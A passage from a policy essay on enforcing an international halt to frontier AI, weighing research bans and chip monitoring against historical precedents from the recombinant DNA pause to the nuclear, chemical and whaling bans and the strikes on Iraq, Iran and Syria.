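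Chip inspectors could not enforce that restriction by themselves. A study that Scher cites found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing than eight H100s provide, so researchers could have developed them on clusters that the draft leaves unmonitored. The coalition would have to watch people, though it would not have to catch everyone. Scher guesses, without much confidence, that banning the research would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch the 4.2 years in the table to 42, and the 1.5 years to 15. In practice progress would probably slow less, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. One lucky discovery could also shorten the delay by several years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,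 is thought to have cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own.

A halt lasting decades therefore needs a research ban that mostly works. Watching tens of thousands of specialists is much less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer, so the defenders have chosen the better option. But the critics are right that monitoring would have to extend beyond data centers. The specialists would also lose more freedom than people who handle uranium, because the ban would restrict what they may teach and publish.

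### Acting early

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, replies that monitoring can stay narrow if governments act soon. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. As long as no dangerous model exists, inspectors can concentrate on large clusters and let people use existing models. Once somebody has trained a dangerous one, governments must watch every cluster that could run it. Deleting it would not reassure them, because a copy would take up roughly one ordinary external drive and no one could prove that every copy was gone. Barnett wants governments to start preparing even if they do not yet want a halt.

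The industry's growth supports him. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If that continues, a year's delay would leave inspectors with about 2.5 times as much computing power to locate. A government that began recording sales today would know in a year where about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power sold by then had gone. Its records would still omit the older chips, which may be enough for a secret project.

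Progress in automated AI research weakens the case that the monitoring would be mild. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. In June 2026 Scher wrote that by the time any agreement took effect, AI systems would probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Peter Barnett would still let people run existing models freely, because he does not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of a dangerous model includes one that can substantially help to develop another. If a model that anyone can download already meets that definition, or soon will, it is too late for the narrow monitoring he describes. A research ban would also lose much of its force, because copies of the model could do the work without human experts, whose jobs officials could track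 and whom they could deter with prison. This is still a reason to hurry, because delay would make the problem worse.

Researchers could settle much of this by measurement. They could train small models every year with the newest published methods, using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and no data from larger models. If the computing needed for a given capability fell 2-fold each year, a limit of 16 chips might last for years, but if it fell 20-fold, the limit would be useless almost at once. Researchers could also give AI systems a few chips and no human help, and measure how much the systems improved training methods. Scher says that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing holds back frontier research, and this experiment would show whether small clusters are dangerous in the hands of an automated researcher. A government that knew where its own AI chips were could invite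 foreign inspectors to look for them without help, then count how many clusters they missed and how many lawful businesses and private homes they had to search to find the rest.

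## International bans kept or broken without armed force

Inspectors who discover a hidden data center still have to get its owner to switch it off. Defenders of a halt hope this can be done without bombing it, and they can point to bans under which governments and scientists gave up dangerous or profitable activities without any threat of attack. Some of these bans have lasted for decades, but others failed quickly, and the Soviet Union secretly broke one for most of two decades.

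### Whether states comply only when little is at stake

Chayes and Chayes (1993), two American lawyers who had both served in government, offer the optimistic explanation in *On Compliance*. They assume that states generally keep their treaties. Governments negotiate for years to get terms that suit them, and officials then follow the rules because reconsidering them every day would take too much time and because they think the law binds them. They admit that nobody could prove this with statistics, since there is no sensible way to weigh the borders Iraq respected against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

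When a state does break a treaty, they think the usual cause is vague wording, a lack of money or trained staff, or a change that takes longer than the negotiators expected. Sanctions would not fix any of these problems, and they are expensive and hard to organise. Most treaties also don't need perfect compliance, just as most communities accept that drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit.

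Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states mostly comply, but argue that governments may keep their treaties because they avoid signing difficult ones. Similarly, school orchestras that lose most of their rehearsals may still make few mistakes because they have switched to easier music. They call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. States gain more by cheating on a deep treaty, so deterring them takes a heavier punishment, one that at least cancels out the gain.

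In one model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each punishes cheating by abandoning the agreement for a time. A cut of 5 per cent holds if the punishment lasts two rounds, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on assumptions about trade, but they show that an agreement can be too ambitious for its members to uphold just by threatening to end it.

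From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for over twenty years they discharged at least three times the limit and sometimes thirty times. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks and detain it if it did not, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the detentions. But officials could not have detained ships for breaking a rule that nobody could check, so the change to visible equipment mattered as much. The same reasoning supports counting AI chips instead of policing algorithms.

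The Krasnoyarsk radar is a good case for Chayes and Chayes. The Soviet Union built it in the 1980s about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a treaty on missile defence required such radars to stand at the edge of the country. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. However, the United States had also tied progress on later arms agreements to its removal, and Downs and colleagues count such pressure as enforcement.

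By this measure, a halt to frontier AI would be very deep for a government that expected to control the technology and profit from it, but shallow for one whose leaders expected the technology to kill them. The comparison with speeding drivers also fails if a single violation could kill everyone.

### The biologists' pause

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories, but so far as anyone knows, every researcher complied. Few laboratories could do the work, and they relied on one another for materials. Stanley Cohen, who had helped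 invent the recombinant DNA method, required people who asked him for one of its main tools to promise not to use it for dangerous experiments.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They replaced the pause with safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and kept it only for the most dangerous experiments. The next year the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. When Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, tried unapproved gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy in 1980, he lost some of his grants. A funder could therefore punish a researcher for doing forbidden work abroad, provided he still wanted its money.

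Researchers gave up little in the pause. It delayed them by about seven months, and they expected to do most of the experiments later. There was also no industry to resist it. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, did not co-found Genentech, a pioneer in making drugs with recombinant DNA, until 1976. An AI company that stopped today would have far more to lose. Asilomar is more useful as an example of how to end a pause, because the scientists let safer experiments go ahead without waiting for proof that every experiment was safe.

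### Nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The moratorium collapsed before there was a treaty, though Matthew Barnett cites it as one that became a treaty. Each government had made only its own declaration, which it could withdraw. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume testing, though it did not do so immediately. In 1960 France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests, including the largest explosion ever set off, at about 50 megatons. It must have prepared them in secret while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States resumed two weeks later, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

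At that time weapons designers could still learn a great deal from each new test, so governments gave up a lot by observing the moratorium, and the only penalty for breaking it was that the other side would test too. The 1963 treaty was easier to keep because it banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, and left governments free to test underground.

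The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid every nuclear explosion, but it is not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear test explosions in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996.

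India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions that it had mostly lifted within about three years. North Korea has declared six nuclear tests this century. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network detected all six, according to Floyd (2025), *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*. North Korea kept testing despite much harsher sanctions than India and Pakistan faced.

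Punishment therefore explains little of this restraint. The established nuclear powers had already learned most of what they needed from testing, and since 1994 the United States has checked its weapons with computer models and other methods. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expect it to backfire if the United States resumes full tests, because rivals would also test and catch up. Keeping the ban is now close to what the United States would do anyway.

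Some American officials disagree. In October 2025, President Trump ordered a return to nuclear testing. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) quotes an official who accused China of a secret explosion on 22 June 2020. Instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor, and he thought a large underground cavity had muffled the blast. China called the charge an outright lie, and a Washington research institute found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The test-ban organisation detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but its network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tons of TNT, just over 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's power. Its head accepts in a speech that confidence is under strain below that level (CTBTO, 2026).

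In March another official told the Senate that the government had not decided what to test, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Russia said in September that it was keeping its moratorium but would respond to an American test, Sputnik's *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026) reported. By the start of October neither country had announced a nuclear test. The United States had instead blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect muffled tests, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). This is a more sensible response to an unproven suspicion than a nuclear test would be.

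A halt to AI could fail for the same reason. If inspectors cannot find small clusters, each government can suspect the others of training models on them, and a government that wants to resume training can cite that suspicion even if nobody has cheated.

### The Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. At first rich countries had to halve their consumption by about 2000, but in 1990 the members decided to phase CFCs out completely. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and stop selling to those countries in 1993. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply and help from a fund that has since approved over $4 billion for their factories and governments. Every country eventually joined. The world has phased out about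 99 per cent of the chemicals covered by the treaty, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

Both sides of the dispute over whether treaties need enforcement cite the Montreal Protocol. Chayes and Chayes note that four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were poor countries that lacked the expertise, so the members offered technical help, not sanctions. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that the treaty mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. They add that most of the early reductions came before governments had ratified it.

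Their judgement is fair for the first cuts. A small number of companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, was developing substitutes to sell. It is less convincing for the complete phase-out, which reached countries where hundreds of millions of people were about to buy their first refrigerator. China and India joined only after rich countries had promised the fund. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and several governments paid to close its factories. Production there stopped at the end of 2000, evidently through a combination of pressure and aid.

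The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol involved CFC-11, a gas used to blow foam, whose production was supposed to end by 2010. In 2018 American scientists reported that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators found that foam makers there were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 the extra emissions had largely disappeared without any sanctions against China.

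This fits Chayes and Chayes's view, because the government had failed to control small companies and had little reason to protect them once foreigners exposed them. A government that secretly wanted an AI project of its own would behave differently. The time detection took is also less reassuring, because it was about six years even though the gas had spread through the atmosphere worldwide and scientists were measuring it continuously, and a secret training run would leave no such trace in the air.

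### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Members could exempt themselves from a decision by lodging an objection, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did so. The United States then put pressure on Japan. One American law let the president ban fish imports from a country that undermined the whaling agreement, and another required the government to cut that country's fishing in American waters by at least half. Japan withdrew its objection. Downs and colleagues mention these laws as examples of enforcement by a single state.

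The threat soon stopped working because, by the end of the 1980s, the United States had reserved nearly all the fish in its waters for its own fleet and had little left to withhold. Japan meanwhile hunted whales under a clause that permits whaling for research, and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program was not for scientific research, but Japan started a smaller one the next year. Norway kept its objection to the ban and has hunted commercially since 1993. American officials have formally declared several times that Norway was undermining the ban, but no president has imposed trade sanctions on it for this.

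Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling, but only in its own waters. It set a limit of 383 whales for 2020, compared with about 640 killed in a year under its last research programs. Worldwide, whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, but since 1990 they have seldom killed more than 2,000 a year for commerce or research. The moratorium explains only part of this decline, because whales had become scarce and cheaper oils had replaced whale oil. It required little change from most countries but more from Japan and Norway, where people still hunted whales for meat, and both countries found ways around it.

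An earlier episode, in whaling, counts against trusting records of compliance. Soviet fleets concealed about 180,000 kills over three decades, and their ships carried no international observers until 1972. Russian scientists began to reveal the concealment in 1993. In an article published that year, Chayes and Chayes wrote that whaling nations had fully observed the International Whaling Commission's quotas and that the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. They were right about the quotas but not about the compliance.

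The moratorium was also supposed to be temporary. The Commission promised to review it by 1990, and its scientists worked out a cautious method for setting new quotas. But most members had come to oppose commercial whaling altogether, so they never set any, and Japan gave this as a reason for leaving. This is the kind of indefinite pause that Barnett feared, though it did not require a police state. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys earlier treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, and finds none that specified when its restrictions should end altogether. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify the conditions for resuming safely. States might be more willing to wait if they knew the conditions, though they could still disagree about whether developers had met them.

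### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and forbids its members to develop, make or keep biological weapons. It provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, when its leaders thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, so the treaty required it to give up little more.

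The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its program. Military laboratories and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. Their work included genetically altering germs, with techniques related to those discussed at Asilomar, which Soviet scientists had attended. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. The clearest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992. The breach brought no formal penalty, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

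None of Chayes and Chayes's usual causes explains this. The Soviet leaders understood the ban and could have obeyed it by doing nothing. They chose to break it when they had little chance of being caught and no penalty to expect, as Downs and colleagues would predict. They also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, and inspections might have removed that excuse.

Pasechnik's defection seems to support the draft AI treaty's protection for whistleblowers, but the Soviet biological weapons program had run for some fifteen years before he left, and the thousands of others who knew about it had stayed silent or gone unheard. A dictatorship could probably keep an AI laboratory's staff quiet for as long, though hiding the laboratory's electricity supply would be harder.

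### A court without police

These treaties bound governments, whereas a halt to AI would also have to restrain companies and researchers. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, therefore suggests studying the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. The court acts only when national courts are unable or unwilling to prosecute, and a body enforcing an AI treaty could do the same. Pearce wants some international oversight because a company might otherwise break the rules in one country and profit from the result in another.

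Pearce warns that even a demanding treaty could be useless if it cannot compel others to cooperate, and the International Criminal Court's record supports this. The court has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. Sudan's president Omar al-Bashir visited South Africa in 2015, and Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia in 2024. Both host countries were members of the court and had a duty to arrest their visitor, but they let him leave. The Philippines, which had left the court, did hand over Rodrigo Duterte in 2025, but by then he was no longer president and his family had fallen out with his successor.

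An AI researcher working for a powerful government would probably be as safe from arrest at home as Putin is. A warrant could still stop the researcher from travelling freely, and might put off people who want careers abroad. It would deter companies less, and Pearce accepts that companies, not individuals, would be the main target. Pearce also thinks governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court deal with AI at all. Governments that want a halt therefore need to promise in advance to share evidence, freeze assets and refuse to host an offender's data centers, and they need a reason to keep those promises when the offender is an ally.

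### When a ban holds

The cases differ in what people gave up and in what they risked by cheating.

| Ban | What people could do instead | Whether others could see a breach | What a violator risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Other experiments, then a return to most of these | Partly, in a small field | Colleagues' disapproval | No known breach |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Little | Yes, except for small underground tests | Tests by rivals | Collapsed within three years |
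| Nuclear tests since 1996 | Use computer models | Yes, above about 500 tons | Tests by rivals, and sometimes sanctions | Fewer than 12 tests in thirty years |
| CFCs | Use other chemicals | Yes, but slowly | Loss of trade and aid | About 99 per cent phased out |
| Commercial whaling | Use other oils and meat | Mostly | Loss of fishing rights, for a time | A few countries continue |
| Biological weapons | Rely on other weapons | Hardly | Nothing definite | A vast secret Soviet program |

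Substitutes helped most of these bans, but they are not enough. The Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons and still cheated on the biological weapons ban. A halt that let companies keep selling their existing models would give them a partial substitute, but it would not satisfy a general or chief executive who wants the most capable system in the world.

Bans are also easier to enforce when there are few producers. The CFC ban was easiest to enforce when a few large chemical companies made most of the supply, and the breach came from small workshops. Frontier AI still depends on a few chip makers, but production could spread to smaller developers as the amount of computing required falls. Making breaches visible helps governments punish them, and it also gives governments less excuse to cheat first, since they can see that others are complying.

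Several of these bans were easy to keep because the people involved agreed that the danger was real. Berg's colleagues feared the same accidents he did, and scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Soviet leaders, by contrast, saw biological weapons as an advantage, and many governments still see AI that way.

Benefits for joining can offset some of this disagreement, as the Montreal fund did for China and India. Downs and colleagues also mention admitting only states that will rarely need to cheat, so that members can agree to more and enforce it more strictly. That might suit a trade agreement, but whoever stayed outside could undermine an AI halt.

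Downs and colleagues emphasize punishment, but they concede that new technology, changed prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They add that nobody knows much about how to cause such changes deliberately. A frightening accident might persuade governments that AI is dangerous, but nobody can control when one happens, and it might come too late.

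## International bans enforced by armed force

Governments have sometimes enforced a ban with warships or bombers when persuasion and trade penalties failed. The closest precedent for using coercion to abolish coercion is Britain's naval campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867. Most later cases concern nuclear or chemical weapons.

### The campaign against the slave trade

British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). So when Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, Britain was restraining itself before anyone else. Abolitionists expected other countries to follow. Most promised to, but few made much effort to keep the promise.

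In peacetime the Royal Navy had no right to stop foreign merchant ships, so Britain negotiated treaties that let each side search ships flying the other's flag and set up courts with judges from both countries to decide whether a captured ship was a slaver. These courts heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people (Martinez, 2008, *Antislavery Courts and the Dawn of International Human Rights Law*). But a captain could avoid being searched by flying the flag of a country that had not signed such a treaty. Many chose the American flag, because the United States refused to allow searches until 1862.

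Britain was rougher with weaker countries. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships without Portugal's consent. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, "so much the better", since several of its colonies would suit Britain well. Portugal protested but signed a stricter treaty in 1842. When Brazil let its agreement on searches and joint courts lapse in 1845, Parliament passed a similar Act, and British courts began to condemn Brazilian slave ships on their own authority.

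The seizures did not stop the trade. By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak in the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape blame this largely on Britain's decision in 1846 to stop charging higher duties on foreign sugar, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. Brazil began to enforce its own ban that September, and within about two years hardly any slaves were arriving.

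The patrols intercepted only a small part of the traffic. *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century* (Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues, 2014) estimates that about 9,000 slaving voyages set out after 1807 and that navies stopped fewer than a quarter of them. Only one in three captured ships had slaves on board. Navies and governments freed 180,969 people, while slavers landed 2.8 million in the Americas, so about 6 per cent escaped slavery there.

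Even so, Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. The two figures are compatible, because the campaign succeeded mainly by getting governments to close their ports. The 80 per cent figure may be too high, since some Brazilian politicians had their own reasons to end the trade, including fear of slave revolts. Martinez concludes that neither force nor law would have been enough alone, and that the trade ended when countries enforced their own laws.

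### What the campaign cost, and who benefited

About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at roughly 1.8 per cent of Britain's national income every year for sixty years. The navy, diplomacy and courts accounted for only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the rest came from lost trade and more expensive sugar, which Britain would have suffered even if it had given up slaving without sending any patrols. Enforcement still occupied between a sixth and a quarter of the navy's ships at its height in the 1840s.

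Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence to domestic politics. Protestants outside the Church of England saw slavery as one of the sins for which God would punish the country, and they often held the balance between the main parties. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that principle mattered more than interest, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Few countries have sacrificed so much on principle, but the enforcers of an AI halt might not need to be as principled, because they would also be protecting themselves.

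French and American critics suspected that Britain wanted to control the world's shipping. Events in Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, gave later critics better evidence that Britain had motives beyond ending the slave trade. In December 1851 British warships attacked the town and drove out its ruler, Kosoko, who had been trading in slaves. They installed his rival Akitoye, who signed a treaty against the trade. Ten years later Britain annexed Lagos. *The Lagos Consulate, 1851–1861* (2009) attributes both the attack and the annexation to a mixture of causes, including the slave trade, commerce, missionary ambition and rivalry with France.

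The charge that the whole campaign was a cover for empire is weak. Kaufmann and Pape point out that Britain's West African bases had almost no other use for decades, and nobody in 1807 could have planned on the European conquest of Africa in the 1880s. But the campaign did give Britain a reason to depose the ruler of Lagos, and the British rule that followed lasted until 1960, long after the Atlantic slave trade ended in 1867. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), the treaties also popularised the idea of enforcing humanitarian rules by military means, and abolition became a guiding norm for "civilisational" intervention.

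The people taken off the ships did not always become free in practice. Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that about 55,000 of them went to the British Caribbean, where sugar colonies were short of labour after emancipation, and some had no choice. Cuba and Brazil let employers treat many of the freed people as slaves. Martinez describes a woman who was freed by the joint court but then sent by a Cuban family to work on a sugar plantation. When she hid her daughter so that the family could not sell the girl, the authorities imprisoned the mother.

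Legal limits that can restrain an overbearing navy also protected slave traders, at least for a time. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman landed at Gallinas, on the West African coast, and burned the slave traders' storehouses with the local chief's agreement. The trade there fell sharply. Then a new foreign secretary circulated his lawyers' opinion that such raids were illegal, and the trade resumed. One of the traders sued Denman for £180,000, and British captains largely gave up the raids until a court found for Denman in 1848.

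The campaign against the slavers shows that coercion can reduce coercion. It is weaker support for using force against a danger that may not exist, because the slavers were already harming people everyone could see.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All five still have nuclear weapons, and many other members consider the promise broken.

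If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, where each of those same five countries has a veto. The treaty prescribes no penalty. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on an ally's. In the 1970s the United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on American protection, to abandon their weapons work.

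### Iraq

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted inspections of the reactor. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors. Israel did not, and the Council imposed no sanctions.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concludes from Iraqi sources that the attack triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. Ten years later, despite much inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Admirers of the raid believe it kept the bomb from Saddam Hussein, but Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs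 and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

The Gulf War stopped Iraq's nuclear program. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, an American-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out in 1991, and the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors found the nuclear program more advanced than they had expected, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They dismantled the program over the next few years, while Iraqi officials obstructed them and trade sanctions impoverished ordinary people. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

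The inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and had found no banned weapons of any importance by the time the United States invaded in March 2003. The American government said Iraq was hiding such weapons. Its own investigators later established that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Well over 100,000 civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

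Braut-Hegghammer has written that air strikes on Iraq between 1991 and 2003 were largely ineffectual and that overthrowing the regime proved disastrous. The later strikes had little left to destroy because inspectors had already eliminated most of Iraq's weapons programs. Disarmament had succeeded, but the inspectors could not convince the US government, which expected Iraq to deceive it. Saddam made this worse by staying vague about whether he still had the weapons, partly because he wanted Iran to fear them.

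### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but inspectors who arrived in 1992 found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 the US government considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon. American officials feared a war that might kill hundreds of thousands of people, since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Instead, the US made a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

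The freeze lasted about eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It now has dozens of warheads, and no government is likely to attack it over them. A promise of safety in exchange for disarmament is worth little if the stronger side can break it later, and North Korea's leaders could see what happened to Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. He gave up his weapons programs in 2003 and lost power and his life in 2011, after NATO had bombed his forces.

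### Iran

Iran's opponents have tried many kinds of pressure against its nuclear program. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz by changing their speed. It probably ruined about 1,000 of them, which Iran replaced within about a year. Assassins also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists.

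The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, limited further enrichment to 3.67 per cent and admitted more inspectors in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly found Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump left the deal in 2018 anyway, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, fairly close to the 90 per cent usually needed for a bomb.

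On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, but the IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

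The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum that would have required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a temporary waiver of sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement soon broke down in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

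In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Its inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that the inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected the request for access was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports.

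By early December the strait was still largely closed and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. Inflation in Iran had reached 89 per cent in October, according to Soha's *Iran cảnh báo ngừng xuất khẩu dầu* (2026). Trump said on 1 December that he no longer needed an agreement, and three days later he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

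Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, which counts in favour of the strikes. But nobody outside Iran knows what has happened to the uranium, which would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The war also had other causes and aims, so not all of its harm can fairly be blamed on nuclear enforcement.

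Under the Protective Actions in the draft AI treaty, the coalition is supposed to certify when the dangerous work has ended, but a country that has just been bombed may refuse to let anyone in to check. A country may also be reluctant to list its data centers in the first place, because it may see the list as a set of targets.

### Syria

In September 2007, Israel also bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building in its eastern desert. Israel said nothing publicly, which let President Bashar al-Assad pretend that little had happened without having to retaliate. Syria cleared the site and, so far as anyone knows, never rebuilt the reactor. Syria did not react as Iraq had to the Osirak strike, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made a new program very difficult.

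In August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Assad agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. By June 2014 an international mission had removed the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals he had declared. The threat achieved a removal that bombing could hardly have achieved, because air strikes might have released the gas and could have hit only known stores.

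But Assad had not declared everything. His forces dropped chlorine on rebel areas from 2014 and killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at an airbase. A year later, after another chemical attack, it struck again with Britain and France. Inspectors could investigate freely only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The threat of force greatly reduced his stockpile, but he continued to violate the ban.

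### Studies of attacks on nuclear sites

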